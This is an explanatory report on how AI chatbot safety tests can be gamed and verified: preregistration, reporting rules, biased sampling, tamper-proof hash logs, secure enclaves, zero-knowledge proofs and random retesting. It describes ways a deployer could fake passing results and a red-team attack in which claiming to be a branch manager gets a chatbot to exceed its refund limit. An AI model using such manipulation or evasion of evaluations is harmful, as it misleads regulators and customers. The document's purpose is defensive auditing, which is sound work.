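Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were written by AI. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. They counted a false result, or hack, if a model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the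 second day at least 53 percent of the time. They tried eleven combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies.

| | Hacks on one model | Failed on the next model | Share stopped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5–87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2–83.7% |

Most of these comparisons used models that had already been released. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering their plan on 25 March 2026 and waiting for the next eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok. Seven cases are too few for a precise rate, but the result agrees with the larger comparison.

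A more cunning researcher might register the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that has worked on the most models so far. The method still stopped at least 60 percent of hacks under either strategy, and it detected real effects about as often as repeating the analysis on the same model did.

The figure for the diaries partly reflects luck. A fair coin would come up heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31 percent of the time, so a model with no bias could easily cross the threshold. About a quarter of all valid combinations of model and configuration crossed it, and configurations that crossed it on one model did so on the next 27 percent of the time. Finding a hack therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next model, which is what the method is meant to achieve. But someone who registered a configuration at random would still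 have got a false result about one time in four. A larger sample or a stricter threshold would fix this. With 100 diaries, a conventional significance test would require 59 percent.

Newer models don't remove the need to commit in advance. Four of the six models released after the registration could be hacked with at least one of the eleven configurations. A researcher who waited for a new model but registered nothing could try configurations until one worked.

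### Drawing the prompts after the plan

The bank can't copy this method directly. A researcher who uses a model to take measurements can use any model that is good enough, but the bank's model is part of its product. A pass on a model released next month would show little about the chatbot its customers use today. The wait would be tolerable, since the median in the study was about ten days.

When it upgrades, the bank could preregister its test plan before the new model comes out. But it would probably have to adapt its instructions to the new model before the test, and it would see some results while doing so.

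For most tests, unseen prompts could replace the unseen model. The bank freezes its chatbot and lodges the plan before an outsider writes the prompts or draws them from a hidden pool. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such pools under controlled access. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) makes a similar point in an invented dialogue, where a sceptic objects that researchers can explore a dataset first and register afterwards, and a supporter answers that they should collect new test data.

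Testing on new prompts removes any advantage the bank gained by luck. The unchanged chatbot has only a 12 percent chance of passing again on new prompts, no matter how many private runs the bank needed to pass its old 100-prompt test.

Even when a test uses new prompts, the bank can exploit what it has learned about the chatbot's real weaknesses. If its private runs show that the chatbot is bad at refunds, personal data and investment advice, it can register a test of the other five categories. The chatbot's true failure rate in those five is 1.3 percent, so it has an 86 percent chance of passing on prompts it has never seen. A lenient judge would also still be lenient on new prompts.

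The outsider could therefore choose more than the prompts. Suppose the bank can test only five of the eight categories. It could register a plan that lists all eight, and the outsider could then pick five at random. There are 56 possible sets of five, so the bank would have a 1 in 56 chance of getting the five safest. The bank could still leave a risk off the list, which is a good reason to combine registration with a minimum suite. To check the judge, the outsider could have people label a random sample of the replies.

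### Vague plans

A test plan is useless if almost any result would satisfy it. Vaccaro shows how much freedom loose wording leaves, using a study of whether language models are swayed by an irrelevant number mentioned before a question. There were 2,430 possible versions of the experiment, combining nine models, three framings of the instructions, three sizes of irrelevant number, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for extreme answers. Depending on the version, the models were swayed more than people usually are, not at all, or in the opposite direction. A plan that said only "We will test whether models are swayed by irrelevant numbers" would have allowed any of these versions.

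Even a plan written as an example can be too vague. Carro and colleagues demonstrated their procedure by filling in the form for an existing student project on a customer-service agent. The entry on success criteria requires the measurements to show reliably whether the agent beats other designs, but gives no figure. That may be enough for comparing research prototypes, but a bank with a similarly vague safety criterion could call almost any result a pass.

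Thomas and colleagues want the rule for eligible models to be precise enough for a third party to apply. The same standard would suit the whole plan. The registry should send a plan back if a third party couldn't use it and the chatbot's replies to work out whether the chatbot had passed. This check wouldn't catch a precise plan for an easy test, but readers could see that the test was easy.

Revision can also weaken a plan. The sceptic in the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues warns that registration achieves little if researchers may register too many hypotheses or update their plans too often. The registry should keep every version with its date, and the report should list any change made after the test starts as a departure from the plan.

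### Time and paperwork

Supporters of registration admit that it takes effort. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), which argues for registration in AI research, cites a survey in which researchers found that it could increase stress and lengthen projects, but still recommended it. The sceptic in the dialogue expects the forms to become more complex as requirements accumulate. The sceptic also doubts that anyone could enforce registration in practice, and argues that without enforcement it would be a needless burden for everyone and "a bottleneck for the honest few".

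Carro and colleagues answer that registration mostly makes teams do the same work earlier. A team has to choose its sample size and scoring rules eventually, and if it does so early, it may discover that its test is too small while it can still fix it. This is a fair answer for the bank, whose plan fits on a page. The extra burden is mainly recording every change and paying an outsider to write prompts.

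Most tests don't need a registered plan. Carro and colleagues advise against using their procedure for very urgent evaluations, for pure exploration, and for routine tests whose methods and decision rules are already standard. They think registration is most valuable when the result will serve as evidence, for instance in an audit. The bank could leave its engineers' practice runs unregistered and register only the test it intends to show to customers or a regulator.

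Deployers may not preregister test plans voluntarily, because many evaluators don't record even basic details after a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The paper's reporting framework includes a plan made before the test, but its online tool leaves such plans to separate registries because it collects only what evaluators are likely to publish.

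### Products that keep changing

A bank that updates its chatbot every two weeks can't negotiate a new plan each time. It could register one standing plan for every release and change only the configuration entry. Vaccaro's form also allows decision rules for later stages if the researcher writes them down in advance. The bank could register its retesting rules this way, including how many failures in a short test would trigger the full one.

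Frequent testing gives an unsafe product many chances to pass. With 26 releases a year and a 5 percent chance of a false pass each time, a chatbot that stays exactly at the limit would have a 74 percent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95²⁶). This matters much less if the bank has to publish every result, because readers would see one pass among about 25 failures.

The bank shouldn't delay urgent repairs to register a test plan. If it learns that customers are talking the chatbot into improper refunds, it should disconnect the refund tool at once. Registration governs only what the bank may claim about the repaired version, which it can test later.

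### Exploring outside the plan

Fixed plans are bad at finding surprises. A good red teamer follows hunches and changes tactics after reading a reply, which a plan that listed every step would rule out. The sceptic in the dialogue adds that if registration becomes prestigious, supervisors will steer students towards predictable studies. A bank that rewards its staff for registered passes could similarly push them towards predictable tests.

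The usual reply is that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. The bank could reserve some of the testers' time for open-ended attacks on the same version of the chatbot. Suppose one tester finds that the chatbot will exceed its refund limit for anyone who claims to be a branch manager. The bank can't calculate a failure rate from this, because the tester went looking for whatever would work, but a single success proves the weakness exists. The bank should fix it and include attacks of that type in the next plan.

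Even with labelling, the bank could announce that the chatbot met every limit in the plan and mention the tester's improper refund in an appendix. To prevent this, the plan should state which discoveries would block the release whatever the registered test shows. For this chatbot, they would include any repeatable way of getting money or another customer's data.

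## Checking that the reported tests were the tests run

A registered plan shows what the bank intended to test. Customers must still trust that the bank ran that test on that version of the chatbot, ran it only as often as it claims, and counted every failure. An outsider can check parts of this by reading a fuller report, inspecting records the bank can't rewrite, verifying a technical proof that a computation took place, or retesting the live product.

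### What a report has to state

The easiest check is a rule about what every test report must contain. NIST published draft guidance of this kind for automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and named deployers among its main readers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, still linked to the draft that July.

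According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators quantify the uncertainty in their results, consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft treats the release of transcripts, the full records of prompts and replies, as an emerging practice.

The international guidance adds that evaluators should say what they left out. If they adjust the test as they go, they should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. These records would expose a bank that kept loosening its judge's instructions until the chatbot passed. They would not reveal that a bank had rerun an unchanged test ten times, because it would have no adjustments to document.

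ISED proposes a minimum set of disclosures for all evaluation reports, including any conflict of interest and the statistical uncertainty. But the set doesn't include the number of runs, which readers can't work out from a confidence interval. For the invented bank, a useful entry would be "personal data: 7 failures in 1,000 goals, 95 percent interval 0.3 to 1.4 percent, second of two official runs, 16 failures in the first".

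A reporting rule doesn't by itself ensure that a report is true, because a bank can lie in a detailed report as easily as in a vague one. But it does turn an omission into a false statement. If a bank runs a test ten times and doesn't mention nine of the runs, it has only been unhelpful. Under the rule, it would have to give a false count to hide them, such as "one run", and a regulator or a court could punish that if the truth came out.

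Both sets of guidance are voluntary, and neither was written mainly for attack tests. NIST's draft focuses on what models can do, and the international guidance explicitly excludes red teaming. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a group that wants independent credentials for AI agents, objects that the draft doesn't discuss results used for certification. It argues that evaluators in that setting need to be independent and to record who has handled the test data.

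### Why publishing some of the data isn't enough

Readers can learn much more from transcripts than from a score. The Princeton researchers used an AI model to check customer-service agents' transcripts against rules, such as verifying a customer's identity and charging the correct amount. The most common violations, for every model, were incorrect charges or refunds, which the agents' overall accuracy scores would not have shown.

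Deployers will rarely want to publish everything, though, and whoever selects the extracts can mislead readers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists details that an organisation "might choose to disclose" about a red-team exercise, including selected examples. Readers would be right to distrust a handful of examples, but they might be less suspicious of several hundred records that look like a random sample.

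In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) showed that a sample of real decisions can be misleading. They imagined a lender that favours one group of applicants. It publishes some of its real cases and decisions, and an outsider compares the two groups' approval rates. The lender can make the rates equal by publishing more of the favoured group's rejections and more of the other group's approvals. But this crude method may distort the incomes in the sample, and an outsider who knows what applicants usually earn could notice.

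Their improved method works in two steps.

1. The lender decides how many approvals and rejections to publish from each group, so that the approval rates match.
2. Among all the samples with those numbers, it picks the one that most resembles its full data. The measure of resemblance is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total distance that the cases in one collection would have to move, on features such as income, to turn it into the other.

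A computer could solve this in a few seconds for up to a few thousand cases. In an experiment with invented data, the lender approved 70 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, and published 200 of its 1,000 cases. The outsider had the incomes of 200 other applicants, but not the lender's decisions about them. The gap in approval rates was 20 percentage points in the full data and less than 10 in the published sample. With the best choice of overall approval rate, a standard statistical test flagged the published sample as unrepresentative about 5 percent of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest one.

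The method also worked on real data. Fukuchi and colleagues took 4,000 records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and selected 2,000 in which Black and white defendants received similar risk ratings. By their measure, the selected records were as close to a separate reference set as a random sample would have been.

These experiments were about fairness, but a bank could do something similar with any collection of good and bad results. If its chatbot failed in 50 of 1,000 test conversations, the bank could publish 200 of them, all genuine, that include only two failures but match the full set's mix of topics, languages and lengths.

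The trick works because the outsider can compare the inputs but not the outcomes. In the invented example, an outsider who also knew the lender's decisions on those 200 other applicants would detect the 20-point gap more than 80% of the time. An outsider could also defeat the trick by choosing which records the lender must publish, provided the lender couldn't delete the bad ones first.

### Logs that the bank can't rewrite

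A *cryptographic hash* can prevent such deletions. It is a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The method is designed so that nobody can feasibly find another file with the same code or reconstruct the file from its code. The bank can therefore give an outsider the hash of a record without revealing the record, and can't later swap in a different one.

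A log for the bank's tests could work as follows.

1. Before each run, the test software records the configuration, the prompts and the number of the run. It sends the hash of this entry to a registry, which notes the time.
2. After each reply, the software records the prompt, the reply and the judge's verdict, and sends the hash of that entry too.
3. When the run ends, the registry picks some entries at random. The bank hands them over, and the registry checks them against the hashes.

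The registry will have a hash with no matching record if the bank deletes a failure, and a run with a start but no end if the bank abandons one that is going badly. The hashes for 1,000 replies take up only about 32 kilobytes. The software should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could identify a short entry, such as "pass", by hashing a few likely guesses.

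Random selection also helps catch a lenient judge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are real failures but the judge flags only 15 of them, so the bank reports a failure rate of 1.5 percent. The log then contains 35 wrong verdicts. If the registry opens 20 random entries and has people read them, it has about a 51 percent chance of finding at least one of the 35. With 100 entries, the chance is about 98 percent. Nearly all the transcripts stay private.

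The log doesn't show runs made outside it. An engineer could test a copy of the chatbot on a laptop until it passed, and only then start the logged system. Bills from the company that hosts the model might show the extra requests, but ten private runs of 100 prompts add only 1,000, which would be hard to spot among 100,000 customer messages a month. As with a registered plan, private runs are less useful to the bank if an outsider supplies new prompts for the official run.

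A hash also doesn't show that a record was true when the bank made it. The bank could log refusals that its chatbot never wrote, and the registry would preserve the false entries.

### Proving that a model produced the replies

Special hardware can address fake replies. A *secure enclave* is a part of a computer chip that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. When a program starts there, the chip calculates the program's hash and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an *attestation*. If the program also hashes the model, the prompts and the judge that it loads, an outsider can confirm that this model got this score on this test.

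*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot in which OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out enclaves with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. They tested an open-source model, which Anthropic supplied as a substitute for its own, on a dataset hosted by the institute. The test ran in the cloud on Nvidia H100 chips. The main aim was to let a developer keep its model secret and an evaluator keep its questions secret.

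The pilot is some evidence that two organisations can set up such a test. But all the partners were cooperating and the model was a substitute, so it is little evidence of how well enclaves would stop a determined cheat or what they would cost for the largest models. The work is still at the research stage. NIST's AI centre has agreed to research such methods with OpenMined, according to the agency's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

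A typical deployer would face further obstacles. The invented bank rents its model, so the company that hosts the model would have to run it in an enclave and provide the attestations. The refund tool runs on the bank's own servers, so an attestation could confirm that the model called the tool but not that the bank's software blocked the refund. The bank could also get genuine attestations for ten runs and publish only the best one, unless a registry counted the runs. Outsiders would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way to break into the enclave.

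A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, you want to prove that you have found a character hidden in a picture of a crowd. You cover the picture with a much larger sheet of card that has a small hole, and line up the hole with his face. The other person sees that you found him but doesn't learn where he is.

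For an AI test, the developer would publish a hash of the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer would also produce a mathematical proof that weights with that hash gave the reported replies to the test prompts. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

The drawback is that the proof takes a lot of computing. A model with 7 billion weights does roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations for each word or word fragment it writes, or about 7 trillion for a reply of 500 fragments. The bank's plan calls for up to 24,000 replies (8,000 goals with three tries each), which comes to about 170,000 trillion operations. The proof has to account for all of them, and producing it takes far more computing than writing the replies did. The developer could reduce the computing by first committing to every reply with a hash and then proving only those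 that an outsider picked at random. As with the log, if 35 in every 1,000 replies were fake, 20 proofs would have about an even chance of exposing at least one, and 100 proofs would almost certainly do so.

Neither technology shows whether the test was a good one. The bank could get a valid proof that its chatbot refused five polite prompts about self-harm. It could also run the proof on one version of the chatbot and give its customers another. To rule that out, the live service would have to provide attestations or proofs for its replies too.

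### Retesting the live product

An outsider can avoid many of these problems by attacking the product that customers use. Of the four kinds of access for red teamers that Ahmad and colleagues compare, only testing after release fully represents the safety of the live system, including how it detects and responds to misuse. But customers may already have been exposed to any problem the testers find.

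The outsider doesn't need to repeat the whole test. As with the backchecks of pollution readings in Gujarat, a random sample may be enough. The chance of catching a misreported category is

chance of catching it = chance of retesting it × chance that the retest reveals the error.

Suppose the bank reports a failure rate of 1 percent for personal data when the true rate is 10 percent. The outsider sends 100 new prompts, tries each one once, and investigates if four or more succeed. This would happen less than 2 percent of the time if the true rate were 1 percent, and 99 percent of the time if it were 10 percent. Catching the misreport therefore depends almost entirely on whether the outsider retests that category. The table gives the chance that a random choice from the bank's eight categories includes at least one that the bank misreported.

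| Categories retested | One misreported | Two misreported | Three misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 46% | 64% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% | 93% |

If the outsider repeats the exercise every quarter with two of the eight categories picked at random, it has about a 68 percent chance of catching a single misreported category within a year, and 90 percent within two. Going through the categories in turn would cover all eight in a year, but once a category had been checked, the bank would know it wouldn't be checked again until the next round.

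Smaller errors are harder to detect. If the bank reports 2 percent for investment advice and the true rate is 4 percent, a retest with 100 prompts and a similarly strict rule for false alarms would detect the difference only 21 percent of the time. With 500 prompts, it would detect the difference 71 percent of the time.

A regulator also has to divide its retests among many banks. Suppose it supervises 100 banks and can retest 20 categories a year. If it retests all eight categories at two or three banks, a bank that has misreported three has about a 2.5 percent chance of being caught. Retesting two categories at each of ten banks would raise this to 6.4 percent, and one category at each of twenty banks to 7.5 percent. The regulator should therefore spread its retests across as many banks as possible, unless it already suspects a particular bank. Even 7.5 percent is low, so if a false pass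 were worth $1 million to the bank, the fine would have to be more than about $13 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. The regulator could also retest the most dangerous categories more often than the rest.

The bank locks an account after three hostile messages, so the outsider would need at least 34 accounts to send 100 prompts in a retest. It should open them as an ordinary customer would and spread the attacks over time, or the bank might recognise the test and apply a stricter filter. Attacks on personal data should target accounts that belong to the outsider's own staff, so that a successful attack doesn't expose a real customer's data.

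The outsider should compare failure rates, not individual replies, because a prompt that failed in the bank's test may succeed in the retest by chance.

A large difference in rates shows that the report doesn't describe the live product, but it doesn't prove that the bank lied. The bank may have loosened a filter since the test, in which case the logged configuration will differ from the one in use. If the configurations match, the outsider can read more of the logged replies to check whether the judge missed failures. If the judge's verdicts are also correct, and the difference is too large to be chance, the outsider should look for easier prompts in the original test, faked replies or private runs that never reached the log.
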